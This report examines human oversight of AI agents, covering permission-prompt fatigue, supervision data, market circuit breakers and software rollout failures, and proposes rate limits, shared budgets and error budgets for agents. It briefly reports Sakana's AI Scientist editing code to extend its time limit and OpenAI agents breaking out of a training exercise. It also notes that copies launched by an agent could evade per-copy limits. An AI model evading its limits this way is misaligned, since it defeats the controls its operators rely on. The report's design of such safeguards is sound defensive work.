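Anthropic reports that 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate for such testers is between about 12% and 16%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the odds of a refusal fell to roughly a quarter of what they had been.

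The reviewer's miss rate therefore rises with the number of actions. If an agent sends ten prompts an hour, its user reaches the fiftieth after five hours, compared with 30 minutes at 100 an hour. From then on, the user's miss rate is about 95%, hardly better than having no reviewer. The automatic check's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, so people with something to lose might do better. The comparison between early and late prompts may also be flawed, because someone who clicks through quickly will see more prompts, and the testers who passed 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic published the study to support a change to its own product. The software developer Simon Willison discussed it on a weblog in August 2026. He accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but wants more independent evidence for the company's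 separate claims about resistance to hostile instructions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

### How people oversee agents in practice

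The broadest data on how users supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and measure how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. On its public API, which other firms use to build agents on Claude, Anthropic could see only separate tool calls (single uses of a tool). It had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 of them.

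Most turns in Claude Code were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, and only the longest grew. The 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it, along with the models' ability.

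| | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often than new users do, but this doesn't show that any particular user changed. People who dislike working with an agent may give up long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the data.

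On the public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones such as writing a compiler. Involvement was therefore lower where mistakes are harder to spot. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who grant more independence. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

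Only 0.8% of the API actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people reviewed only those, the workload would fall by a factor of 125. An agent that takes 100,000 actions a day would still need 800 reviews, or almost 27 hours of work at two minutes each. The shop's workload would fall by much less, because refunds are hard to get back, while nearly half the calls in the sample were for software engineering, where users can undo most changes.

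### Giving up oversight or changing its form

People seem to be giving up on reviewing permission prompts. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 the rate had risen to 97%. By then, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

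Anthropic's February study interprets the change differently. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting, which Anthropic sees as a form of active monitoring. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, also considers the evidence more nuanced than the claim that nobody reviews anything.

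The approval rate can't settle this, because it depends mainly on how many requests are harmless. Suppose again that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. A reviewer who refused only harmful requests would approve 99.99%, and one who never read anything would approve 100%. The observed rate is 93%, so most refusals must have been for reasons other than harm, such as an approach the user disliked. A reviewer who refused 7% of requests at random would have the same approval rate as one who refused every harmful request and enough clumsy ones to reach 7%, but would approve about 93% of the harmful ones.

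The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous for the same reason. Users may have paid less attention, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. Distinguishing careful reviewers from careless ones requires requests already known to be harmful, so the experiment with planted commands is more informative than millions of ordinary approvals.

Interruptions are weak evidence too. The rise from 5% to 9% is four more interruptions per 100 turns. If each turn used to bring one prompt and the user refused 7% of them, switching to auto-approval removes seven refusals per 100 turns, more than the interruptions add. At a refusal rate of 3%, it removes only three. People also interrupt for many reasons, most commonly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about preventing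 harm, although a correction may prevent it.

The agent now does part of the oversight itself by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This uses human attention well if the agent stops at the right moments, but the study did not establish that it does, and an agent that is confidently wrong won't stop to ask.

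A controlled experiment and a long line of older research provide fairly strong evidence that people check single actions badly. The evidence that they have replaced those checks with effective monitoring is much weaker. Researchers could test this by planting a harmful action in an auto-approved session and recording whether the user notices and how long the agent runs before the user stops it.

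### One company's data

Nearly all the figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which sells the agents and benefits if customers need to supervise them less. The figures cover only Claude, mostly in software work, where users can test the code by running it. In law or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, and users may trust agents more slowly or check them less well.

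Anthropic's sample could make oversight look weaker than it is, because Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review an agent's work later, and some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. Other errors could make oversight look stronger than it is. For example, Claude tends to overestimate human involvement. The sample also counts tool calls, so an agent that makes thousands of small file edits counts for far more than one that makes a single large payment.

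Engineers in the workforce study did not take up agents at random, so those who did may differ from those who didn't. In earlier research on its staff, Anthropic acknowledged that its engineers hold a privileged position, with early access to new tools. Few other firms have staff so used to agents or so many agents per person. A shop with one refund agent and two supervisors may be far from the limit of its reviewers' time, while a customer-service firm with thousands of agents could exceed that limit without anyone having measured it.

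### Getting more from the same attention

Reviewers can cover more if they check larger units of work. Claude Code users refuse only 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Reviewing one plan for 100 seconds takes as long as reviewing fifty prompts for two seconds each, and the plan shows how the steps fit together. But users often reject a plan only because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how much harm they prevent. An agent may also later do things that weren't in its plan. Passi and Singh recall that when experiments run by Sakana AI's research agent, the AI Scientist, took too long, the agent tried to extend a time limit by editing the code.

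Records can be shorter too. The log of the agents that looked up presidents' birthplaces is 7,230 words long and takes 29 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, for a question with a one-line answer. Passi and Singh want developers to highlight the few signs a reviewer can act on instead of displaying everything. In the biology laboratory they studied, agents had to work out from video when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked the analysis without reading any code, by glancing at a plot of the left and right legs' positions. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

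The plot worked because the researcher knew how flies walk. Passi and Singh list four conditions for effective oversight: such knowledge, the ability to see what the agent is doing, control over it, and the ability to step in on time. They warn that without these, the person in the loop mainly serves to take the blame. The shop could build a similar check by plotting each hour's refunds as a share of the order value. That share should stay roughly level unless the products or the policy change.

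A quick check of this kind catches only errors that change what it displays. In the fly analysis, one programming language counts video frames from zero and another from one. An agent that overlooks the difference attaches every label to the wrong frame, yet the plot still looks plausible. In the shop, if an agent sent the correct refund amounts to the wrong customers, the refund chart would stay level.

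## What have limits on speed and size achieved in financial markets and software operations?

If a firm's staff can't read everything an agent does, they can still limit how much the agent does before they check its work. Stock exchanges, brokers and software companies have long used such limits because their machines act far faster than the people in charge of them. Regulators and the companies have published detailed accounts of failures.

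### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about 36 minutes. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official timeline at length. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010) gives a second-by-second account from the executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the E-mini market.

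| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:27 | The program has sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini trades just under 1,070 points |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini reaches 1,056, and CME's system pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at 1,056.75 |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
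| About 2:48 | The E-mini reaches 1,097 |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

The fund's program limited its selling speed with a target of 9% of the volume that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Volume during the crash was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day, and the limit rose with it. At the earlier volume, the program would have needed about an hour and three quarters to sell what it sold in 13 minutes. The refund shop would make the same mistake if it capped refunds at a fixed share of complaints, because a faulty agent that provoked complaints would raise its own cap.

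By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The fund alone had been selling about that many every 24 seconds. Falling prices were also triggering stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a given level. Duffy describes a stop order for 150 contracts that pushed the price down far enough to trigger others. Another stop order took the price to 1,056, where more were waiting. By then the chain had moved the price six points, about half a percent, which was the threshold at which CME's system stopped matching orders. Traders could still place bids during the pause, and enough did that the price rose when trading resumed.

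The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause didn't remove the seller, so it seems to have worked by giving buyers time. This is only one case, though, and CME has an interest in crediting its own system. SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, began to recover at about the same moment, although it had not been paused. Traders in SPY may have followed the futures price, or buyers may have been about to return anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short automatic pauses followed by a coordinated reopening.

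Single stocks fared worse. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a mechanism for slowing trade in a falling stock that didn't bind other exchanges. When the NYSE slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, orders went to exchanges with fewer buyers, and 104 seconds later the price reached one cent. Duffy says the same happened to the manufacturer 3M, but by his own times 3M had hit its low almost five minutes before the NYSE acted. Across the market, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. The circuit breaker for the whole market never triggered, because the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10% at a time of day when the threshold was 20%.

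### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

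The router split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on its eight router servers, a few at a time, and a technician missed one. The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

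When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began filling customer orders and never stopped. It made 4 million trades from 212 orders, nearly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Staff saw the positions growing at the open, so most of the delay came from working out the cause. One attempted repair made things worse, because Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the old function then started running on those as well.

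The SEC's order identifies several checks that were missing or had no power to stop the router.

| Check | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A second technician reviews each installation | Nobody noticed the missed server |
| Error messages raise an alarm | Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about Power Peg before the market opened, and nobody acted on them |
| The router compares orders going out with orders coming in | The router kept filling orders that were already complete |
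| Position limits block further orders | The account that received the shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it stopped nothing |
| Written instructions cover when to disconnect | Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading |

Knight's monitoring screen raised no alarms and did not show the limits, so its users had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were inaccurate when staff most needed them. Knight did limit the price of each order, but the fault was in the quantity, and the limit didn't apply to these 212 orders anyway because they had arrived before the opening.

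Connecting the $2 million limit to the router could have prevented most of Knight's loss. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes. If they built up evenly, an automatic block at $2 million would have acted within a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which on $2 million would be $140,000. This estimate is rough because the account also held unrelated positions. A hard stop on the account might also have interrupted legitimate business on other days.

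### The market access rule

The SEC had already adopted a rule that required such blocks, the market access rule of 2010, which applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, that fall outside a set range of prices or sizes, or that look like duplicates. The size test covers both single orders and orders over a short period, so a program can't avoid it by sending many small ones. Each firm must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

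Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. According to the SEC, their assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router failed. Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't ask whether other systems could send bad orders.

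Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The case supports the controls the rule requires more strongly than it supports the rule itself, which had been in force for a year when the failure occurred and relied on firms to recognise their own gaps.

### Price bands for single stocks

After the flash crash, US exchanges agreed on trading pauses for single stocks that would apply across all of them. Under the first version, from June 2010, a price change of 10% within five minutes paused trading in a stock for at least five minutes. But the pause could start only after a trade had taken place at the extreme price, and a mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy stock.

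From April 2013, exchanges replaced this system with price bands, known as "limit up-limit down", which block trades outside the band before they happen. Moise and Flaherty (2017) explain how they work in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. Each band is centred on the average price over the previous five minutes and moves only when that average has changed by at least 1%. For a large company's stock at $100, the band normally runs from $95 to $105. If the lowest asking price falls to $95, the orders at that price have 15 seconds to clear. If they don't, trading stops on all exchanges for five minutes and resumes with an auction.

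The 15-second stage avoids many unnecessary halts. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), which made the bands permanent, cites analyses showing that over 90% of these episodes end in less than five seconds.

Moise and Flaherty, who worked at the SEC, found fewer pauses in large stocks under the bands than under the first system, but more in smaller ones. In a sample from summer 2014, large stocks and funds entered the 15-second stage 181 times, while smaller ones did so hundreds of thousands of times despite their wider bands. Smaller stocks have fewer buyers and sellers, so an ordinary gap in trading can look like a crash. The bands also used unreliable starting prices for stocks that hadn't traded at the opening, and pauses became much rarer after exchanges corrected this in 2016.

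It is less clear whether the bands prevented mistaken trades. Moise and Flaherty found no overall fall in cancelled trades, while the exchanges' assessment found a decrease. The exchanges counted all cancelled trades in one security on one day as a single event, which partly explains the difference. The SEC sided with the exchanges and cited another staff study that found less extreme short-term volatility.

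Choosing the width of a band means trading off misses against false blocks, as with automatic checks on agents. Until the 2019 order, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day. The wider bands let through many mistaken trades, and their sudden narrowing at 9:45 caused pauses unrelated to volatility. The SEC approved narrower bands for the opening even though, based on the exchanges' figures, 15-second episodes in that period could quadruple. The exchanges expected traders to adjust their prices to the new bands. The SEC asked the exchanges to check whether this happened and to report on the bands every quarter and every year.

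### When halts made matters worse

The bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after falls in Asia. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the SEC counted 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that hold many stocks and trade like a single one. Those 327 products halted about three times each on average, but 80% of exchange-traded products did not halt.

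Many of the stocks these funds held had not yet opened, so traders couldn't work out what a fund was worth. They offered fewer shares at worse prices, and the prices soon hit the bands. ICI, the fund industry body, reports that some halts began within a minute of trading starting or restarting. One commenter told the SEC that a five-minute halt was too short for the underlying markets to settle, but that the bands prevented many clearly mistaken trades.

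The market-wide breaker, which should stop all trading for 15 minutes once the S&P 500 index falls 7%, failed in a different way. According to an SEC research note summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, SPY, a fund that tracks the index, fell 7.8%, but the official index fell only 5.2%. The index used Friday's closing price for every NYSE stock that had not opened, and by 9:35 only 38% of the NYSE stocks in the index had opened. An automatic stop depends on accurate measurements, and this breaker would probably have triggered if the index had used current prices.

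In 2017, exchanges changed the rules so that trading in a halted stock resumes only after an auction on its main exchange. If the auction produces no price, the exchange extends it and gradually widens the range of allowed prices. When the SEC approved the price bands permanently in 2019, the new procedure had worked during volatile trading in February 2018, but there had not yet been another day like 24 August 2015.

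China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted less than a week in January 2016. It paused trading for 15 minutes when a main share index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when the index fell 7%. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the regulator suspended the breaker from 8 January. After the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to end trading, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to do so before the market closed.

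### Do traders rush to beat a halt?

The magnet effect is the idea that a threshold for halting trading can pull prices towards it. Traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt sell earlier, and their sales bring the halt closer. In research reviewed by Moise and Flaherty, Goldstein and Kavajecz found that traders sped up as the US market-wide halt of October 1997 became more likely. That was the only such halt up to the time of the review. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman also found that a circuit breaker made people trade sooner, though it didn't affect how well prices reflected information. The evidence that traders hurry is therefore stronger than the evidence that hurrying makes prices less accurate.

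Studies have reached different conclusions about how price limits and trading pauses affect volatility. Lee and Kim report that daily price limits reduced volatility in Korea, but Kim and Rhee found that limits in Tokyo only delayed price changes. Brogaard and Roshak report that the first US single-stock pauses led to fewer extreme price moves but made prices less efficient. Corwin and Lipson found that traders use a pause to cancel old orders and enter new ones, which fits what happened in the E-mini. But Jiang and colleagues found that a halt in one stock is followed by heavier trading and higher costs in related stocks.

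Much of this research compares halted stocks with others, but exchanges only halt stocks that are already in trouble, so it is hard to separate the effects of the halt from those of the trouble. The evidence for short pauses that interrupt a chain of automatic orders is stronger than the evidence for halts as a cure for panic. A pause gives buyers who have stepped back only briefly time to return, but it can do little when the bad news is real.

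### Releasing software in stages

Software companies limit reach instead of stopping the activity. In a staged release, a change first goes to a small group of machines, called a canary. Engineers watch these machines for a set time, then extend the change to larger groups, or "rings". If something goes wrong, they withdraw the change before it reaches the next ring. Checks are partly automatic and partly human, and the size of each ring limits the damage a missed fault can do.

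CrowdStrike, a security company, released the main code of its Falcon software in stages, but did not do this for all of its updates. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) says that new code went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else, and that customers could stay one or two versions behind. Small files describing new kinds of attack went out separately so that the company could respond quickly. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Windows machines that received it in those 78 minutes crashed. TechTarget's *Microsoft: Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M devices* reports that Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, under 1% of all Windows machines.

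The file called for a comparison with a 21st piece of data, but the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory that it shouldn't have. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the program that validated the file missed the error because it also assumed 21 inputs. Earlier files of the same type had worked because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never needed to read it. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but didn't repair those that had crashed. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

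If one machine in 1,000 had received the file first, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, provided that a person or an automated check noticed the crashes and stopped the release. Small rings are more likely to miss rare faults. A fault that crashes one machine in 10,000 has about a 57% chance of appearing among 8,500 machines, but is almost certain to appear among 85,000. Staging security updates also means that customers in later rings wait longer for protection against new attacks. CrowdStrike nevertheless introduced rings for these files too, with a waiting period after each one.

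A stage of a rollout protects only against faults that can appear during that stage. Knight also installed its code over several days, but the orders that used the new switch didn't arrive until 1 August, after the installation was over. The earlier stages had therefore tested almost nothing relevant.

### Amazon's mistyped command

Amazon's storage service, S3, failed in February 2017 after an employee ran a routine command. According to the *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2017) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the employee meant to remove a few servers but mistyped an input, and the tool removed many more. The employee had permission and was following an established procedure, so checking either would not have helped. The outage lasted roughly four hours, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Blames Unplanned System Restarts for S3 Outage* (2017).

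Amazon then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would leave a part of the system below its minimum capacity. Slower removal gives staff time to notice a mistake, and the minimum limits the total damage even if nobody notices. The two limits cause little inconvenience, since engineers seldom need to remove many servers in a hurry.

In a system with many dependent parts, an outage can continue long after the original fault stops. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) describes a failure of an Amazon database service that caused errors for just under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted more than 14 hours. Connection errors in another service, which spreads traffic across servers, began almost three hours after the database errors ended.

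### Which features made the difference

Knight had a monitor, a position limit and staff who were watching, but none of them could stop an order automatically. CME's pause took effect automatically, before the next trade. The price bands improved on the first single-stock pauses by blocking extreme trades instead of reacting to them. Even an alert supervisor acts too late when a system can build up $2.5 million of unwanted positions in a second.

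Successful limits also matched the size of the losses they were meant to prevent. CME's threshold of half a percent was small enough to catch a chain of stop orders within about a second. The market-wide breaker on the same day allowed a fall of 20%, so it was useless against a crash that did its damage at half that level. Limits can also be too tight, as they were for smaller stocks, where trading was constantly interrupted.

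A limit's coverage matters as much as its size. Accenture's price collapsed on exchanges that the NYSE's mechanism didn't cover, and the later bands closed that gap by applying everywhere. The equivalent for an AI agent is a limit on the combined actions of all its copies, across all its tools. If the refund agent can also issue store credit, a cap on card refunds alone still lets it overpay through store credit.

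### Where AI agents differ

A share order has a price, a quantity and a current market value, so a computer can add up a broker's exposure after every trade. Refunds can be totalled in a similar way, but many agent actions can't. Nobody can say in advance how much harm will come from sending a customer the wrong email or changing a line in a shared database. A firm can still count such actions, but under a limit of 100 emails an hour, a harmless reminder and a leaked contract each count as one email.

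Knight's fault was also easy to tell from normal business, because the router sent thousands of times more orders than it should have. But an agent can do harm at an ordinary pace. Suppose the shop's twenty copies issue 200 refunds a minute between them, averaging $50 each, or $10,000 in total. A cap of $15,000 a minute would quickly stop a copy that repeated every refund a hundred times. But if one refund in ten goes to someone who shouldn't get it, the shop loses $1,000 a minute while the total stays at $10,000, so limits on speed and size would not catch the fault.

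Staged release carries over better to AI agents, but it can miss some failures. CrowdStrike's file crashed machines because they all ran the same software and read the same data, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on what each customer writes. A new version may therefore do well in the first 1% of conversations and later fail on a request that none of them contained. Someone who wants to exploit the agent can also wait until the release is complete.

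Agents may respond to limits as traders do. Sakana's AI Scientist tried to get around its own time limit by editing it, though it did not have a trader's fear of being locked out of a market. CME's threshold was part of the exchange's own system, where no trader could change it, and an agent's limits also need to be somewhere the agent can't change them.

Exchanges can also cancel trades after the fact, a remedy that most agents lack. On the evening of the flash crash, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made at a price 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. They could do so because they had complete records of both sides of each trade and rules for cancelling clearly mistaken ones. An agent that emails a customer's medical details to a stranger also leaves a record, but no one can reverse the disclosure once the stranger has read the email.

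## How are limits on AI agents set, and when may they be loosened?

Firms that run AI agents have begun to limit them much as exchanges and brokers limit trading programs. The firms cap what an agent can spend, how many steps it can take, what it can access and how fast it can act, and stop it when a measurement crosses a threshold. The table shows how the shop might set such limits for one copy of its refund agent, which issues ten refunds a minute averaging $50 each, or $720,000 a day.

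| Limit | Possible setting | Harm that still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Spending ceiling | $800,000 a day | Bad refunds up to the ceiling |
| Step ceiling | 40 tool calls per complaint | A harmful action within the first 40 |
| Scoped permission | Refunds only on the order in the complaint | A wrong amount on the right order |
| Rate limit | 10 refunds a minute | Bad refunds at the usual pace |
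| Delay | 30 minutes before each payment | Faults that nobody notices while payments wait |
| Automatic halt | Stop if hourly refunds pass 5% of sales | Faults that leave the total unchanged |

Telukunta and colleagues recommend limits on an agent's computing, cost, elapsed time and number of attempts. If the agent makes no progress within the allowed attempts, a fallback procedure or a person takes over. They also recommend giving every agent its own credentials, which the system checks on each call, and automatically halting and isolating an agent when monitoring shows it has broken a fixed rule. Under IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, operators first slow an agent's tool calls, then cut off sensitive resources, and use a permanent kill switch only in critical cases.

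A delay before an irreversible action gives people time to cancel it. Many email programs, for example, hold a message for a few seconds so that the sender can call it back. If the shop holds each refund for 30 minutes and notices a fault within 30 minutes of the first bad one, it can cancel every bad refund. This works only if the fault is visible while the refunds are waiting. If the shop learns of faults only from its bank statement, the delay doesn't help, because it postpones the loss and the discovery by the same 30 minutes.

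Few actions need every limit. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide for developers, sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for a person's approval. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers, so they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. If a reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default, such as not paying a refund. If unanswered requests were approved instead, more actions would go unreviewed when reviewers were busy.

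### How a token bucket works

Many online services use the token bucket, a simple algorithm for limiting rates. A bucket holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens a minute until it is full. Each action uses one token, and an action that finds the bucket empty has to wait. In any period of t minutes, an agent can therefore take at most

b + r × t

actions. Suppose the refund agent's bucket holds 50 tokens and gains 10 a minute. If 80 complaints arrive at once after a quiet spell, the agent pays 50 refunds immediately and the other 30 over the next three minutes. It can never make more than 60 payments in a minute or 650 in an hour.

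A counter that resets every hour is easier to build, but it lets an agent use two hours' allowance within minutes. With a limit of 600 refunds an hour, a faulty agent could issue 600 at 10:59 and another 600 at 11:00. The token bucket would allow at most 70 in those two minutes.

Tokens can also stand for dollars, so that a $400 refund uses eight times as many as a $50 one. The bucket then limits reach as well as speed. It also sets a maximum for exposure before stop, while the earlier formula gave only an average. Suppose the bucket holds $750 and gains $500 a minute, which matches the agent's ordinary business. If the shop can stop the agent within 90 seconds, it can lose at most $750 + $500 × 1.5 = $1,500, even if every refund is bad.

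If stopping the agent takes 30 minutes, the same bucket allows a loss of $15,750. To bring the loss back to $1,500, the shop would have to cut the refill to $25 a minute, a twentieth of what the agent needs for its normal work. A rate limit therefore can't replace a quick stop unless the agent does much less work.

### When agents multiply

If each agent has its own bucket, the firm's total limit rises with the number of agents. One hundred copies of the refund agent could together issue 5,000 refunds at once and then 1,000 a minute, even if every copy stayed within its own limit. An agent that can launch copies of itself could use them to exceed its limit, because each new copy would start with a full bucket.

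The remedy is a bucket that all the copies share, including any they launch. A shared bucket alone would let one faulty copy use up all the tokens, so the shop might require a token from both the copy's own bucket and the shared one. Telukunta and colleagues suggest separate rate limits and budgets for groups of agents, which keeps a fault in one group from using up another's allowance. The shared count also has to be current, because copies that check a minute-old total can exceed the limit by whatever they do in that minute.

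A cap on the total number of agents may be less of a sacrifice than it seems. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes an experiment in which computing use rose in direct proportion to the number of agents, while performance peaked and then fell, so each agent added past the peak cost money and made the results worse. The peak will vary with the task, so a firm would have to find it for its own tasks.

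In *It’s the Agents, Stupid!* (September 2026), the management writer Tom Davenport argues that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. He reasons that agents need a person in the loop and that people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". His examples include OpenAI agents that broke out of a training exercise. Wright (2026), in *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation*, reports similar concern among other experts.

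A cap on the number of agents is practical because inspectors can count agents more easily than they can measure their reach. It also limits how many pairs of agents can affect each other.

But Davenport offers no measurements to support the figure of ten, and the right number depends on how much attention each agent needs. One person could keep six agents busy if each needed two minutes of attention after every ten minutes of work, or 31 if each needed those two minutes only after an hour of work.

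The number of agents is also a poor measure of leverage. Nine agents with access to a bank's payment system could do more harm than 10,000 working on a proof in a sealed environment, and a firm could obey the ban and still get more done by making each of its nine agents faster. The ban would also prevent useful work. Davenport's first example is a swarm of about 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, though OpenAI could not rule out that they had drawn on a human researcher's data. Criminals would probably ignore the ban, and Davenport notes that hackers already use swarms.

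Other writers would govern how agents interact instead of how many there are. Bariach (2026), writing with Harry Law, argues in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that agents that behave well individually may not behave well as a group. They therefore call for investing as much in the conditions and incentives of the agents' shared environment as in the agents themselves. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, proposes dividing powers over agents among several institutions, as markets do, so that someone harmed by a result can reach an authority able to correct it. Neither work is a reply to Davenport, and both proposals are compatible with a cap on the number of agents.

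Davenport addresses one alternative, having agents monitor one another. He objects that even the Google DeepMind researchers who are counting on this call it an unsolved problem. The miss rates of coding-agent classifiers show that automatic checks work to some extent, but those classifiers judge one action at a time, so their results give little evidence about harm that arises from thousands of individually harmless actions.

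### Error budgets

The limits so far stay where someone sets them. An error budget adjusts itself to results. It comes from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, and Telukunta and colleagues extend it from outages to an agent's decisions:

error budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions

If a shop wants its AI agent to get 99.9% of refunds right, its error budget is ten errors per 10,000 refunds. Errors include invented facts, policy breaches, actions outside the agent's scope and cost overruns. The agent's autonomy depends on how much of the budget is left. It might issue refunds of up to $500 without approval while more than five errors remain, and up to $50 while one to five remain. Once the budget runs out, every refund would need approval.

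Linking an agent's autonomy to a budget gives a firm a rule, agreed on before anything goes wrong, for tightening checks. Telukunta and colleagues believe this link is new. Their three studies cover past agent failures, the tools on the market and the maturity of firms' practices, and the rule's effect on real agents is still untested.

Its main flaw is that the permitted harm grows with volume.

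| Decisions | Errors allowed at 99.9% | Success rate needed to allow only ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.999% |

If a shop keeps the same target error rate while handling a hundred times as many refunds, it can lose a hundred times as much money and still meet the target. That may be acceptable if sales have grown by the same factor. Such growth in errors is harder to accept when each error is a leaked medical record, because a thousand leaks harm a thousand patients however many other records stay private. A fixed limit on the number of errors or the money lost avoids this problem.

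The budget also depends on what counts as a decision. If the agent's log counts looking up an order, choosing an amount and sending the money as three decisions instead of one, the budget triples for the same refunds. A plain count of errors also treats a $5 overpayment and a deleted database as one error each, so the shop should weight errors by their cost.

Undiscovered errors don't count against the budget. If reviewers find only half of the mistakes, a budget of ten allows about 20, so less careful review leaves the agent with more freedom. Staff who want to keep a useful agent running also have a reason not to report its mistakes. Finally, reviewing the budget once a month is too slow. If the twenty copies get one refund in ten wrong, they make 20 errors a minute and use up a budget of ten in 30 seconds.

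### Calibrated conservatism

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from May 2026, describes Calibrated Collective Oversight, a method that adjusts after every action and comes with a proof. An agent proposes several actions and scores each by how useful it seems. One option is always a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or passing the case to a person. Several overseers, which can be weaker models or simple rules, then also score every option.

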